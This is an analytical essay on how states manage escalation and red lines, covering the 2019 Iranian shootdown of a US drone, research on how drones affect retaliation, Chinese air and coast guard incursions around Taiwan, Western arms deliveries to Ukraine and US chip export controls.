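At about 4 a.m. on June 20, 2019, Iran shot down an American RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, over or near the Strait of Hormuz. The United States said the drone was in international airspace, about 34 kilometers from the Iranian coast. Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace, and the commander of the Revolutionary Guards said, "Borders are our red lines." According to the United States Institute of Peace, Iran had fired at another American drone a week earlier. The Houthis, an Iranian-backed group in Yemen, had shot one down a week before that.

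Another Iranian commander said that an American P-8 patrol plane with 35 people on board had entered Iran's airspace at the same time, and that Iran had chosen not to fire at it. If that is true, Iran treated crewed and uncrewed aircraft differently, as Lin-Greenberg's theory predicts. The United States denied that any of its aircraft had been in Iranian airspace.

President Trump told reporters that day that nobody had been in the drone and that a crew "would have made a big, big difference", according to the White House transcript. He also guessed that somebody "loose and stupid" had fired by mistake. This gave Iran a chance to call the shootdown a mistake, although the Guards' commander had already described it as a clear message.

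That evening the US military prepared to strike three sites in Iran. Trump later said that he asked how many people would die, was told 150, and stopped the attack ten minutes before the strike because it was not "proportionate" to the loss of an unmanned drone (Lemire, Mascaro and Riechmann, *How Many People Will Be Killed?*, 2019). But Trump approved a US cyberattack that disabled computers controlling Iranian rocket and missile launchers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. struck Iranian military computers after downing of drone* (2019). He also announced more sanctions.

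It is hard to say how much the absence of a crew affected the outcome. It did not stop Trump from initially approving a strike. Mark Esper, whom Trump had just asked to become secretary of defense, recalled in his memoir that the president fixated on the price of the drone and wanted to hit something worth more. Trump first approved the option likely to cause the most damage and casualties, according to Esper's account as summarized in the Iran Times' *Trump wanted to attack Iran in abstract but backed away* (2022).

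Trump's story of a last-minute question is also doubtful. Former officials told PBS NewsHour that the options would have come with casualty estimates from the beginning. According to a news report excerpted by Small Wars Journal, he had already heard the figure of 150 earlier in the day. He also had other reasons to hold back. He had campaigned against "endless wars", congressional leaders had warned him about escalation, and the television host Tucker Carlson was privately urging him not to attack.

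Events later that year make the drone's lack of a crew look more important. In September Iran attacked a Saudi oil complex with missiles and drones, and Trump again considered a harsh response but did nothing. In December a rocket attack on a base in Iraq killed an American contractor. Esper wrote that this crossed a red line and that "we had to respond". American aircraft bombed the Iranian-backed militia responsible, and days later an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, the Iranian general who oversaw such militias. Soleimani was killed partly because US intelligence believed he was about to launch attacks on Americans. But the United States bombed the militia after a single American death, and it had carried out no bombing after losing a drone worth more than $100 million.

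### More incidents, milder incidents

*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg 2025) extends the argument to the history of American and Israeli drone operations. Its central claim is that drones make confrontations more frequent but each one less likely to grow into a wider conflict. It also gives reasons that the shootdown experiments did not test. Drones can collect intelligence that helps a government avoid a dangerous confrontation. A drone attack may also offend the target's honor less than an attack by a crewed aircraft, and so make the target less inclined to hit back hard.

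Lin-Greenberg describes drones as adding rungs to the escalation ladder, the traditional image of a conflict as a climb from mild measures to extreme ones. Drones give a government an option that is riskier than a protest but safer than sending a pilot. His Cold War example is Gary Powers, the American pilot whom the Soviets captured in 1960 after shooting down his spy plane. The incident wrecked a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News, in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, that the summit would very likely have gone ahead if the plane had been a drone, because both governments would have preferred to say nothing. Nobody can test that claim, but Powers's imprisonment certainly made it harder to keep the incident quiet.

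But a safer option is also more tempting. Lin-Greenberg calls this a moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when failure has less serious consequences. In a February 2026 talk reported by Vercesi (2026) in *The Remote Revolution*, he weighed this effect against the "escalation control" that comes from milder reactions. Whether drones make the world more dangerous overall depends on which effect is larger.

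A simple way to compare them is to multiply three quantities:

expected retaliatory strikes = missions × chance of a shootdown × chance of a strike in response.

The survey of 78 officers in Lin-Greenberg's dissertation has a figure for each. The last row applies those figures to 100 crises in which a government could send one mission.

| | Drone | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Would launch the mission | 63% | 31% |
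| Would shoot down an intruder | 51% | 10% |
| Would strike after a shootdown | 21% | 57% |
| Strikes per 100 crises | about 7 | about 2 |

The 100 crises produce 63 missions, 32 shootdowns and about 7 strikes with drones, compared with 31 missions, 3 shootdowns and about 2 strikes with crewed aircraft. The officers were much less likely to retaliate for a drone, but there were ten times as many shootdowns, so the number of strikes almost quadrupled. Strikes would have increased unless the chance of one after each drone loss was below 6 percent, a tenth of the chance after a pilot's death. In general, if drones multiply shootdowns by k, total risk rises unless the chance that each one escalates falls to 1/k of what it was.

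These numbers are not an estimate of the real risk. The officers answered questions about three different situations: a raid on a chemical weapons plant, an armed aircraft approaching a base, and an attack on an unarmed reconnaissance plane. The 51 percent were willing to go as far as shooting down the drone, but might not have done so at once. The 21 percent were four of nineteen officers. The calculation also counts every strike equally and leaves out the pilots who would die in crewed aircraft.

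In Lin-Greenberg's surveys of the public, by contrast, the type of force made no significant difference to whether people wanted to launch the raid. Respondents were about four times as willing to shoot down a drone as a crewed aircraft, but about a third as likely to want a strike after losing a drone as after losing a crewed aircraft. The greater willingness to shoot drones down therefore nearly cancels the weaker desire to retaliate. If every government behaved like the drone teams in the wargame, which never recommended a strike, extra missions would add no strikes. The evidence that losing a single drone provokes less is fairly good, but it does not establish that drones lower the total risk.

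### When a drone is more than equipment

The players were all planning for the American military, and the surveys covered American officers and citizens. Lin-Greenberg recommends repeating the games with players from other countries and with civilian officials, who usually make the final decision. A country with a handful of drones might react more strongly to losing one than a country with hundreds. He also expects that repeated losses could make a government less restrained, especially once they interfere with its operations. The wargame included only one shootdown, so it did not test the effect of repeated losses.

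The drone in the game was also unusually easy to give up. A Predator cost just over $4 million, compared with $17 million for the Liberty, and one player joked that Katunia was helping the Air Force retire its old drones. An officer on another drone team said the United States could send in special forces or bomb the wreckage if the aircraft were extremely sensitive, despite the risk of escalation. Esper's account of Trump and the Global Hawk suggests that losing an expensive aircraft can push a leader toward retaliation even when nobody has died.

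Whether a drone is armed also matters. The Predator in the scenario carried no weapons, and Trump called it fortunate that the Global Hawk was unarmed. Armed drones can kill people on the other side, and a government that has just lost soldiers to one has little reason to care that no pilot was aboard. A government's restraint after losing a drone is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to damage done by one.

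Another problem is that a drone's owner may consider a flight a cautious way to test a border, while the defender considers it the start of an attack. Lin-Greenberg ran a second scenario in which a Katunian attack aircraft flew toward a base used by American forces and did not answer radio calls. When the aircraft was a jet with a pilot, the teams looked for innocent explanations, such as a defection, a lost pilot or a broken radio. When it was a drone, they more often assumed hostile intent, and one team called its plan a "turkey shoot". Some of the difference was practical, because warning shots are useless if nobody is on board to see them.

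A mild response can also put people back in danger. The team that planned fighter escorts for its next drones would have put pilots within range of the same missiles. It had also threatened to use force after another attack, so a second shootdown would have been harder to ignore than the first, even if only a drone was lost.

### If nobody is flying it

There is almost no direct evidence on whether autonomy changes these reactions. Lin-Greenberg's experiments compared crewed aircraft with remotely controlled ones, and he told MIT News that the effect of drones with more autonomy is an open question. RAND has run a wargame on decisions by machines, but that is a different comparison.

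His theory gives little reason to expect that shooting down an autonomous drone would provoke even less than shooting down a remotely controlled one, since neither has anyone on board. However, each loss would matter less if autonomy let a military field many cheap drones, but might matter more if a rival could recover secret software from the wreckage.

The effect on denial is probably larger. Governments can already deny that a drone is theirs, as Russia did in 2015. One American team in the wargames preferred a drone for its reconnaissance mission partly for that reason. With an autonomous drone, as with the patrol boats, the owner could instead admit owning it and blame a software fault.

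A rival would find a claim of malfunction hard to disprove, but would not have to believe it. Players facing the Katunian drone considered whether it was lost or malfunctioning, but still planned to shoot it down if it kept coming. The excuse might protect the owner from retaliation without protecting the drone. It would also become less convincing with repeated use, since a government that keeps launching drones after several "malfunctions" has chosen to accept the risk of another.

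## How repeated incursions become routine: the waters and airspace around Taiwan

Repetition can also help an intruder, because a government struggles to treat a weekly event as an emergency. Typically, a ship or aircraft enters an area it had previously avoided, and the defender protests without penalizing the intruder. The entries continue until both sides expect them. That level of activity becomes the new baseline, and the intruder takes its next step from there. A thirteenth patrol boat looks like a small addition to twelve, even if the rival would once have been outraged by one.

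In Fearon's model, each step takes land from the defender and leaves the defender weaker in the next round. In the events below, China took no land, and the main change was in what each government expected the other to tolerate.

Taiwan governs its main island and several smaller ones, and China claims all of them. Kinmen and Matsu are close to the Chinese coast, and Penghu is in the Taiwan Strait. Pratas, also called Dongsha, is an atoll more than 400 kilometers from the main island, with a small garrison and no permanent civilian population. Taiping, or Itu Aba, is farther south, in the Spratly Islands. China's incursions have mostly involved ordinary ships, piloted aircraft and remotely controlled drones, so they provide evidence about how incursions become routine but very little about AI.

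### Four minutes in the airspace of Pratas

At 5:41 a.m. on January 17, 2026, Taiwan's military detected a Chinese drone near Pratas and warned it off by radio. The drone entered the island's airspace at 5:44 and left at 5:48, according to the Taiwan Security Monitor, a research group at George Mason University. An unnamed Taiwanese security official identified it as a WZ-7 "Soaring Dragon" reconnaissance drone. It flew too high for the island's air defenses to reach.

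The Institute for the Study of War in Washington (ISW, 2026) judged that the four-minute flight near a remote atoll was probably the first time in decades that a Chinese military aircraft had violated Taiwan's airspace. Supposedly civilian Chinese drones had already flown over Kinmen and Matsu, and dozens of high-altitude Chinese balloons had crossed Taiwanese airspace, 13 of them in the first three weeks of January 2026. In July 2024, a Chinese military drone disrupted flights at Matsu's airport without entering its airspace. On December 29, 2025, during a large exercise, the Chinese military released footage that it said showed one of its drones close to Taipei. Taiwan disputed the footage and said that no drone had entered its airspace during the exercise, according to the Taiwan Security Monitor. The flight near the atoll was a small step beyond these incidents, but this time China had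 openly sent a military aircraft into Taiwan's airspace.

Taiwan's defense ministry called the flight "highly provocative and irresponsible". The Chinese command responsible for the South China Sea said it was routine training around "China's Dongsha Island" and was "completely legitimate and lawful", Yang reported in the South China Morning Post.

Su Tzu-yun, a Taiwanese defense researcher quoted by Rediff, thought China was probing Taiwan's rules of engagement. Su noted that the drone skirted the edge of the airspace instead of flying over military positions. ISW thinks China chose an outlying island because it expected that Taiwan and the United States would hesitate to risk war over one. Both explanations fit the drone's route and location, but they are inferences about Chinese intentions.

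### A first strike without a counterattack

Taiwan had declared a red line for incursions into its airspace. In October 2022 its defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, told legislators that any such incursion by China would count as a "first strike", the Taipei Times (2022) reported. Taiwan had long promised not to strike first, which in practice meant holding fire until China fired shells or missiles. Chiu confirmed that the new definition covered every kind of aircraft, but he did not say how Taiwan would respond.

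He softened the line within weeks. According to the South China Morning Post, he said the military would issue warnings before destroying anything. The Taipei Times (2022) explained the difficulty, which was that a counterattack could itself count as starting a war.

Chiu restated the definition in March 2024, replacing the old "first shot" with a "first move" by Chinese military aircraft or ships into Taiwan's territorial airspace or waters. His ministry added that the frontline commander could take "appropriate countermeasures" if identification, interception and broadcast warnings all failed to expel the intruder (Taipei Times, 2024). In June 2024 Chiu's successor, Wellington Koo, said that Taiwan could exercise self-defense if any Chinese aircraft came within 12 nautical miles of its shores. *Taiwan can exercise self-defense if territorial airspace violated* (Wu, Yu and Kao, 2024) reported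 that he named the outlying islands in the same answer. But he also said that the military should respond "in proportion to the size of the attack" (Taipei Times, 2024).

The WZ-7 met the definition because it was a military aircraft that entered the airspace of an outlying island after a warning. Taiwan broadcast more warnings, put the garrison on higher alert and condemned the flight.

Taiwan did not technically break its own rule, because Koo had said that the military could act, not that it must. The procedure starts with warnings, and the drone left only seven minutes after the first one. A missile might also have been out of proportion to a reconnaissance flight, and Pratas had nothing that could reach the drone. Altman would call this line imprecise, because "first strike" suggests the start of a war, while the procedure allows Taiwan to do almost nothing. That flexibility is useful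 in a crisis, but an outsider who knew only the headline would conclude that China had crossed a red line without consequences.

The next flight will be harder to respond to. Suppose Taiwan installs longer-range missiles on Pratas and a second WZ-7 then follows the same route. Shooting it down would be consistent with everything Taiwan's ministers have said since 2022. But China could point to the first flight and ask what had changed, and foreign governments would see that Taiwan, not China, had acted differently the second time. If Taiwan let the second drone pass too, it would have to explain why it had allowed two flights before it could justify shooting down a third. It could wait for a clearly worse flight, such as one directly over the garrison or by an armed drone, but that would in effect move its red line to that point.

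In 2022, Taiwan's forces shot down an unidentified civilian drone for the first time, near a Taiwan-held islet off the Chinese coast, close to Kinmen, according to The Herald's *Taiwan says Chinese drone made 'provocative' flight over South China Sea island* (2026). The civilian drone was within range of the soldiers on the islet, and no government had to admit to losing it. China's military acknowledged the WZ-7 flight within hours, so shooting down the WZ-7 would have been an attack on Chinese forces. Neither drone had anyone on board, and the experiments on drone losses suggest that this would have softened China's reaction, although the participants were American. Who owned each drone and whether Taiwan's forces could reach it probably explain more of why Taiwan shot down one and not the other.

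### The median line fades

A state's airspace extends only 12 nautical miles from its coast. Beyond that, Taiwan monitors a much larger air defense identification zone, where it expects approaching aircraft to identify themselves. Aircraft can fly through this zone without violating a border. The median line, an unofficial boundary down the middle of the Taiwan Strait, also has no legal force, but both sides historically observed it.

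China sent warplanes across the median line of the Taiwan Strait in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China denies that the line exists, according to AP's *Taiwan vows to respond to China's military flight incursions*. That October, Taiwan's defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, told legislators that the line had been a tacit agreement, which China had already destroyed, Taiwan News reported.

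Chinese aircraft crossed the median line 137 times in November 2026, on 15 of 30 days, according to *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026), which draws on the Taiwanese defense ministry's daily reports. A crossing is no longer news in itself, as it would have been five years earlier. When a Chinese military helicopter crossed together with a drone on July 20, 2026, Focus Taiwan's *In apparent 1st, PLA chopper crosses Taiwan Strait median line* (2026) led with the type of aircraft. *What a helicopter's flight in the Taiwan Strait says* (Chung, 2026) adds that the pair stayed east of the line for nearly nine and a half hours, in an area Taiwan has designated as restricted. Analysts suspected that the two were practicing to work with rocket artillery.

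This does not mean that Chinese pressure always grows. Ho and Morris (2026), of the Asia Society, compared January 1 to August 19 in two successive years, again using the ministry's daily reports. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft.

| Detected around Taiwan | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft sorties | 3,603 | 1,763 |
| Share crossing the median line or entering the identification zone | 71.3% | 71.3% |
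| Days without any aircraft | 12 | 43 |
| Navy ships | 1,706 | 1,622 |
| Coast guard and other official ships | 183 | 457 |
| Days with five or more official ships | 1 | 33 |

Flights fell by half while the number of official ships more than doubled, and total activity fell by 30 percent. Flights recovered somewhat in the autumn. Connell's count of 294 sorties in November was the highest monthly total of the year, and the 49 sorties on November 2 were the highest daily total, but the month was still 27 percent below November 2025.

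The number of flights therefore does not follow a simple ratchet, in which each new level becomes the minimum. The kinds of flight come closer to that pattern. China flew half as often in 2026, but the same share of its aircraft crossed the median line or entered the zone, so the old limit did not return when flights declined. The timing also suggests that Beijing controls the pace. Taiwan detected no aircraft on May 14 and 15, when Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing, or on November 28, when Taiwan held local elections. A quiet month may reflect the diplomatic calendar more than a change of policy.

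The counts include only the activity that Taiwan's military detected and chose to report. Ho and Morris caution that the counts cannot establish China's purpose, which is a matter of judgment.

Routine flights also reduce the defender's warning time. Twenty-six Chinese aircraft crossed the line on November 27 in a single announced patrol. If Taiwan's officers see that several times a month, the first minutes of a real attack could look like another patrol. ISW makes this argument about ships as well as aircraft, and thinks dulling Taiwan's sense of threat is one of China's aims.

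### The coast guard's timetable

The sequence is easiest to follow at sea. Taiwan has marked out restricted waters around each outlying island, with a smaller prohibited zone closer to shore. China's coast guard began regularly entering the restricted waters around Kinmen in February 2024 and those around Pratas a year later, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

The Kinmen entries now follow a regular pattern. *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) records four cutters entering in single file at 8:52 a.m. on October 13, 2026, and leaving at 11:08. On October 9, the same four ships had entered and left between about 9:10 and 11:13. Taiwan's coast guard shadows such ships and broadcasts warnings, but the entries continue.

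In June 2026 China extended the practice to several new places within three weeks. On June 1 it sent a coast guard formation into the open Pacific east of Taiwan's main island for what it called law enforcement. On June 5 a Chinese cutter near Pratas sped up, turned sharply and "forced its way" into restricted waters, in the words of Taiwan's coast guard (Blanchard, 2026, *Taiwan, China coast guards in renewed standoff near Pratas*). A survey ship joined it the next day, in what Taiwan called the first coordinated operation by the two kinds of vessel. The cutter left after a 34-hour standoff (Blanchard, 2026, *Chinese research vessel approaches Pratas Islands*).

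On June 11, two ships managed by the Chinese city of Sansha approached Taiping. Taiwan's coast guard reported the ships at 8:28 a.m. and said it had driven them off by 8:43 (Zhang, 2026, *The quiet escalation unfolding around Taiwan's remote outposts*). Taiwan said that Chinese ships had never before entered the prohibited waters there, which extend four kilometers from shore (Space War, *Taiwan says Chinese ships entered waters of disputed South China Sea island*). Eight days later, the day after Taiwan seized a Chinese fishing boat, a Chinese cutter made the first recorded incursion off Penghu (Connell, 2026, *Strait Snapshot, September 2026 update*, earlier monthly entry).

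China then repeated several of these firsts. In October two cutters circled Pratas for about 44 hours before Taiwanese ships pushed them out, ten hours longer than the standoff in June. East of Taiwan, one formation relieved another on July 4, and the coast guard began referring to "normalized law-enforcement patrols". By November 30 it had publicized at least seven patrols there and was calling the latest one "routine", as reported in The Straits Times' *Taiwan condemns post-election Chinese coast guard patrol*. These terms are direct evidence that China wants its incursions to seem normal, which analysts usually have to infer. Connell's count of incursions for the year had reached 72.

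### Speaking as the authority

On December 30, 2025, the second day of the exercise that produced the disputed drone footage, a Chinese coast guard officer radioed a Taiwanese vessel. "Both sides of the Strait belong to one China; we are all Chinese," he began. He then told the crew to communicate in Chinese and warned that armed confrontation would lead nowhere.

Tang and Shen (2026), in *The Performative Strategy Of Cross-Strait Maritime Coercion*, analyze the broadcast using the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that some statements perform an action instead of describing one. An order to speak Chinese presents the speaker as someone entitled to give orders, whether or not anybody obeys. They argue that one such broadcast is only a claim, but that hundreds in the same form from an official body begin to shape what people at sea expect.

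The repetition is well documented. In June 2026 a Chinese cutter passing Green Island, off Taiwan's southeast coast, broadcast that "the ROC does not exist", using the initials of Taiwan's official name, the Republic of China. In September another announced near Pratas that the area was "China's Taiwan". There is less evidence that the repetition has changed anyone's expectations. Taiwan's crews have not accepted the broadcasts' claims. Some answer in English on the international channel, and during the June standoff at Pratas they told the Chinese ship to go home and pursue democracy. The behavior of merchant ships may be a better test. In June Chinese patrols east of Taiwan asked three passing cargo ships for information, including their port of destination. If captains begin to answer such questions routinely, China will have gained some practical authority over those waters without stopping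 anyone.

This approach is modeled on China's actions at Scarborough Shoal, a ring of reefs west of the Philippines. In April 2012 Chinese patrol ships stopped a Philippine navy crew from arresting Chinese fishermen there. The Philippine ships left after a standoff of about two months, and Chinese ships have controlled access to the shoal ever since. In 2024 China formally declared the baselines from which it measures a territorial sea around the shoal. Tang and Shen write that Chinese analysts call this sequence the "Huangyan Island Model", after the shoal's Chinese name, and think China can repeat it elsewhere.

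They also point out that the comparison fails in some respects, because nobody lived on the shoal and no coast guard responded there, whereas Taiwan has 23 million people and a coast guard that responds to each entry. Pratas falls in between. It has no civilian residents, but it does have a garrison, an airstrip and patrol ships, so China could not take control simply by staying after the other side left.

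### Two accounts of who is changing things

Beijing does not consider these operations violations. China says it has "indisputable sovereignty" over Pratas and the surrounding waters, so it treats drone flights there as domestic training and coast guard patrols as police work. In October 2026 a government spokesperson said the patrols were "safeguarding normal navigation and operational order" and blamed the danger of war on the separatism of Taiwan's ruling party, as reported in The Straits Times' *China says it is 'safeguarding order' around Taiwan-controlled South China Sea atoll*. Beijing also presents many of its moves as responses to other governments' actions. It linked the patrols east of Taiwan to talks between Japan and the Philippines about a maritime boundary, and the December exercise followed an $11.1 billion American arms package for Taiwan.

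Taiwan's government says China is creating an illusion of jurisdiction. Chiu Chui-cheng, Taiwan's top official on China policy, expects China to pursue a strategy of "exercising jurisdiction before achieving unification". Raymond Sung, a deputy head of the council that runs Taiwan's coast guard, said in November that China could not acquire jurisdiction "through repeated declarations or forced intervention". Sung was speaking of legal rights, but a practice can become ordinary for the people who work in an area long before a court recognizes it, or even if no court ever does.

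Ho and Morris think the Japanese-Philippine talks triggered the eastern patrols but doubt they were the underlying reason, since China had already extended similar patrols from Kinmen to Pratas. That seems right, but Taiwan has also been changing the situation at Pratas. It finished a wharf there in July 2026, stationed a new patrol boat there, began sending larger ships regularly and confiscated nine Chinese fishing boats in the first nine months of the year, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan upgrades maritime patrol capacity for vulnerable South China Sea outpost* (2026). In October, after Taiwan's coast guard had used a water cannon on another fishing boat, Beijing said Taiwan must "bear the consequences". Taiwan sees all of this as enforcing existing rules. A government that believes the atoll is Chinese can see the same measures as a series of Taiwanese steps, so both governments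 can sincerely think they are only responding.

### How much of it is autonomous

Neither government's account of the Pratas flight mentions AI, and ordinary ships took part in the standoffs. Uncrewed flights continue. On December 3, 2026, a Chinese TB-001, a reconnaissance and attack drone, flew between Taiwan and the Japanese island of Yonaguni, turned around off Ishigaki and returned the same way. *中国軍機の動向について* (2026), a Japanese Ministry of Defense notice on Chinese aircraft movements, reports that Japan sent up fighters in response. The notice does not indicate that the drone was making its own decisions.

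Taiwan is buying uncrewed systems in large numbers. In January 2026, its defense ministry raised a planned purchase of aerial drones from 50,000 to 200,000, according to ISW. By November, the military also wanted more than 1,400 coastal surveillance drones and 1,320 uncrewed boats that destroy themselves when they attack a ship, according to Eurasia Review's *Taiwan To Acquire, Develop Drones To Strengthen Defense, Boost Exports* (2026). The annual Han Kuang exercises included drone and counter-drone drills, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to conduct drone and counter-drone drills in annual military exercises* (2026).

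These numbers do not amount to a swarm, in which drones share information and coordinate their movements through software. Officials at a forum in Taipei said the industry still had to develop and integrate AI that could navigate and make decisions under jamming. They want it because jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, which makes a drone that depends entirely on that link useless.

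There is even less public information about Chinese autonomy at sea. China displayed uncrewed submarines and surface vessels at a military parade in September 2025, but a parade reveals little about what a vessel can do without an operator.

Uncrewed boats may soon take part in the standoffs. Taiwan's coast guard plans to buy 25 small ones, and the manufacturer suggests that such boats could take over some of the work of larger ships. A Chinese cutter could ram or seize one without hurting anybody, and Taiwan would have to decide whether that counted as an attack on its coast guard.

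Taiwan has also become used to Chinese drones east of the median line. It would probably keep tolerating them even if a software update let them choose their own routes, because the update would be invisible from outside.

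## When a small step provokes a large response

Taiwan has met most of China's incursions with protests, radio warnings and ships that follow the intruders. China reacted far more strongly when the United States issued a rule on September 29, 2025, extending its export restrictions to foreign companies at least half-owned by firms on its lists. Ten days later China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for the magnets in weapons and electric cars, and President Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff. Russia repeatedly hinted at nuclear war over Ukraine, but as Western arms kept arriving there, it did not attack the countries that sent them.

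These cases only partly involve AI. Ukraine's supporters mostly sent conventional missiles, tanks and jets. The American restrictions concern AI because they limit the computing power available to Chinese developers, but the 2025 ownership rule covered every product under US export controls. Export restrictions are also an unusual step, since they hold back a rival's capability without directly adding to one's own.

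### Arming Ukraine by degrees

In May 2022 President Biden wrote that American forces would not fight in Ukraine or attack Russian troops unless Russia attacked the United States or its allies. Western governments then expanded their help within that limit. Allison (2025), in *Averting acute escalation in Russia’s war against Ukraine*, sorts their restrictions using a scheme that the political scientist Alexander George devised for Cold War conflicts. Governments can limit the weapons, the targets, the participants or the area of the fighting. Allison's article and the timeline in Responsible Statecraft's *Russian hawks push Putin to escalate as US crosses more ‘red lines’* give this order:

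| Date | Weapon or permission | Russian warning |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | US HIMARS rocket launchers, with shorter-range rockets and a Ukrainian promise not to fire into Russia | A prominent television host said this would "clearly cross a red line" |
| January 2023 | US Abrams tanks | Officials called Western tanks "extremely dangerous" but also of little help to Ukraine |
| May 2023 | British Storm Shadow cruise missiles | A senior diplomat had named long-range weapons as a red line in October 2022 |
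| May 2023 | US consent for Denmark and the Netherlands to send F-16 jets | "An unacceptable escalation" |
| Early 2024 | Longer-range US ATACMS missiles, for use against Crimea | Former president Dmitry Medvedev had suggested considering nuclear weapons if Ukraine targeted Crimea |
| By June 2024 | US weapons fired across the border near Kharkiv | "Fatal consequences" |
| Late 2024 | ATACMS fired deeper into Russia | NATO countries would be "at war with Russia" |

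Biden's advisers approved some of these steps after first judging them too dangerous. In July 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, argued that long-range missiles could put the two countries on the road to a third world war. Officials later said that for each weapon they asked whether Ukraine needed it and could use it, whether the United States had it, and how Russia would respond. When one delivery brought no serious response, they took that as a reason to consider the next. Sergei Markov, a Russian political analyst, said Washington had decided to cut Russia's big red lines into "dozens of small thin red threads" and cross them bit by bit, so that no single event could become a cause of war.

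Russia made its own red line harder to defend by enlarging it. In September 2022 Putin declared more occupied regions to be Russian territory and said Russia would use every available weapon to protect its territorial integrity. Ukraine kept attacking those regions, and by 2024 it was routinely using Western weapons there. Russia's threat to retaliate for attacks on its territory became less credible because it was already absorbing attacks on land it claimed as its own.

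Ukraine also tested limits that its supporters were reluctant to test, using its own drones against targets deep inside Russia. In August 2024 its troops invaded Russia's Kursk region with Western armor and artillery, without telling NATO governments in advance. Putin announced an "anti-terrorist" operation but did not increase his nuclear threats. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky said the idea of Russian red lines had "crumbled".

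Western governments barely moved their limit on sending troops to Ukraine. When President Macron of France refused in February 2024 to rule it out, Putin spoke of nuclear conflict. Germany, Britain, Poland and NATO's secretary-general all rejected the idea, and within weeks Putin had softened his language. The limit was not entirely clear-cut, since Russia claimed that Western specialists were already choosing targets for Ukraine's long-range missiles. But the difference between sending weapons and openly sending soldiers is conspicuous in Schelling's sense, which makes it an obvious place to stop. Nobody has found an equally obvious stopping point between missile ranges of 80 and 300 kilometers.

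### The new doctrine and the new missile

On September 12, 2024, Putin warned that letting Ukraine fire Western long-range missiles into Russia would make NATO a direct party to the war. On September 25 he announced changes to Russia's nuclear doctrine, its published statement of when it might use nuclear weapons. Under the revised text, Russia would treat a conventional attack on it by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack by both, which could justify a nuclear response. The text did not specify how much support would make an attack joint.

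Russia then brought thousands of North Korean soldiers into the war, and the United States lifted its ban on deeper strikes. That decision became public in mid-November, though Allison dates it to October in one passage and to November in another. Ukraine began firing the missiles, Putin signed the revised doctrine, and within days Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with the Oreshnik, an experimental ballistic missile that can carry nuclear warheads. The missile carried a conventional warhead, and the United States received notice of the launch through a channel meant to reduce nuclear risk.

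The launch was a dramatic signal, but it fell far short of the war with NATO that Putin had threatened. Russia hit a country it was already bombing and did not use a nuclear weapon. Allison thinks the doctrine was probably meant to discourage Western governments from building up Ukraine's missile stocks. Like other nuclear powers, Russia would not want a public document to commit it in advance to using nuclear weapons.

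Russia also had few good ways to punish Ukraine's supporters. In June 2024 Putin suggested arming other countries or groups to strike Western targets, but Russia needed its weapons for its own war and was turning to Iran for ballistic missiles. The United States had threatened severe consequences for any use of nuclear weapons, and China, whose support mattered to Russia, also opposed their use.

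### The attack on the bombers

In June 2025 Ukraine destroyed many of the strategic bombers in Russia's nuclear forces at their bases, using small drones that its agents had smuggled nearby in trucks. Allison writes that no non-nuclear state had ever damaged a nuclear power's deterrent in this way. Ukraine could point out that the same aircraft had been launching missiles at Ukrainian targets. It had a weaker justification in May 2024, when its drones attacked two of the radar stations that warn Russia of incoming nuclear missiles. An American official objected that the radars had played no part in the war. Russian doctrine, read literally, could have justified nuclear retaliation for the radar attack.

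Russia responded to the loss of the bombers with more missile and drone attacks on Ukrainian cities, and with no nuclear weapons.

AI had a limited role in the attack. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said that human operators worked alongside AI, and that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route to the target. The SBU had reason to make its technology sound impressive, and its statement did not establish how many drones relied on AI to finish the flight. Even if its account is accurate, AI served as a backup for a broken radio link. Russia would have lost the same bombers if every drone had kept its connection, so the attack is poor evidence of how a government reacts to autonomy.

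### Prudence or exaggerated fear

Defenders of the gradual approach can point out that Russian and NATO forces avoided a direct war throughout. Each small step gave Western governments time to watch for movements in Russia's nuclear forces before taking another, and Russia never faced a single event large enough to require a response.

Critics reply that this caution hurt Ukraine. Ukrainian forces could not fire American missiles at the airfields that Russian aircraft used for their glide-bomb attacks. Until the spring of 2024 they could not use American weapons against forces attacking the Kharkiv region from the Russian side of the border. Germany under Olaf Scholz never sent its Taurus cruise missiles. Allison concludes that American policy "appeared overcautious, certainly from early 2023".

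The two sides disagree about what Russia would have tolerated if the weapons had come sooner. Kursk is the critics' best evidence, because it was a sudden, large step that Putin played down. But it came after more than two years of smaller steps, which may have changed what Russia would accept. Allison acknowledges that nobody can establish why Russia held back without records of how its leaders made decisions. The critics seem to have the better case for 2023 and 2024, when Russia had already left several declared red lines unenforced, but their case is weaker for the first months of the war, when each side was still learning the other's limits.

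George Beebe of the Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favors military restraint, warned in September 2023 that as Washington grew more confident Russia would not retaliate, Putin's critics at home were pressing him harder to enforce some red line. If Beebe was right, a series of steps that drew no retaliation could make the next one look safer while it was becoming more dangerous. Russia's launch of the Oreshnik missile fourteen months later partly fits his warning, but Russia did not take the drastic action against a Western country that he feared.

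### From chips to company ownership

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. An October 2023 rule also covered chips sent to other countries for companies headquartered in China or Macau. The limit was still incomplete, in Altman's terms. The rule did not expressly mention rented computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and Chinese companies began renting chips in data centers in countries such as Malaysia.

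The Biden administration again widened its controls on chip technology and equipment in December 2024. China responded by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). In April 2025 China placed export controls on seven rare earths, but that response followed Trump's worldwide tariffs and had little to do with chips.

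In January 2025 the outgoing administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of controls on AI exports. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so American policy was not tightening steadily.

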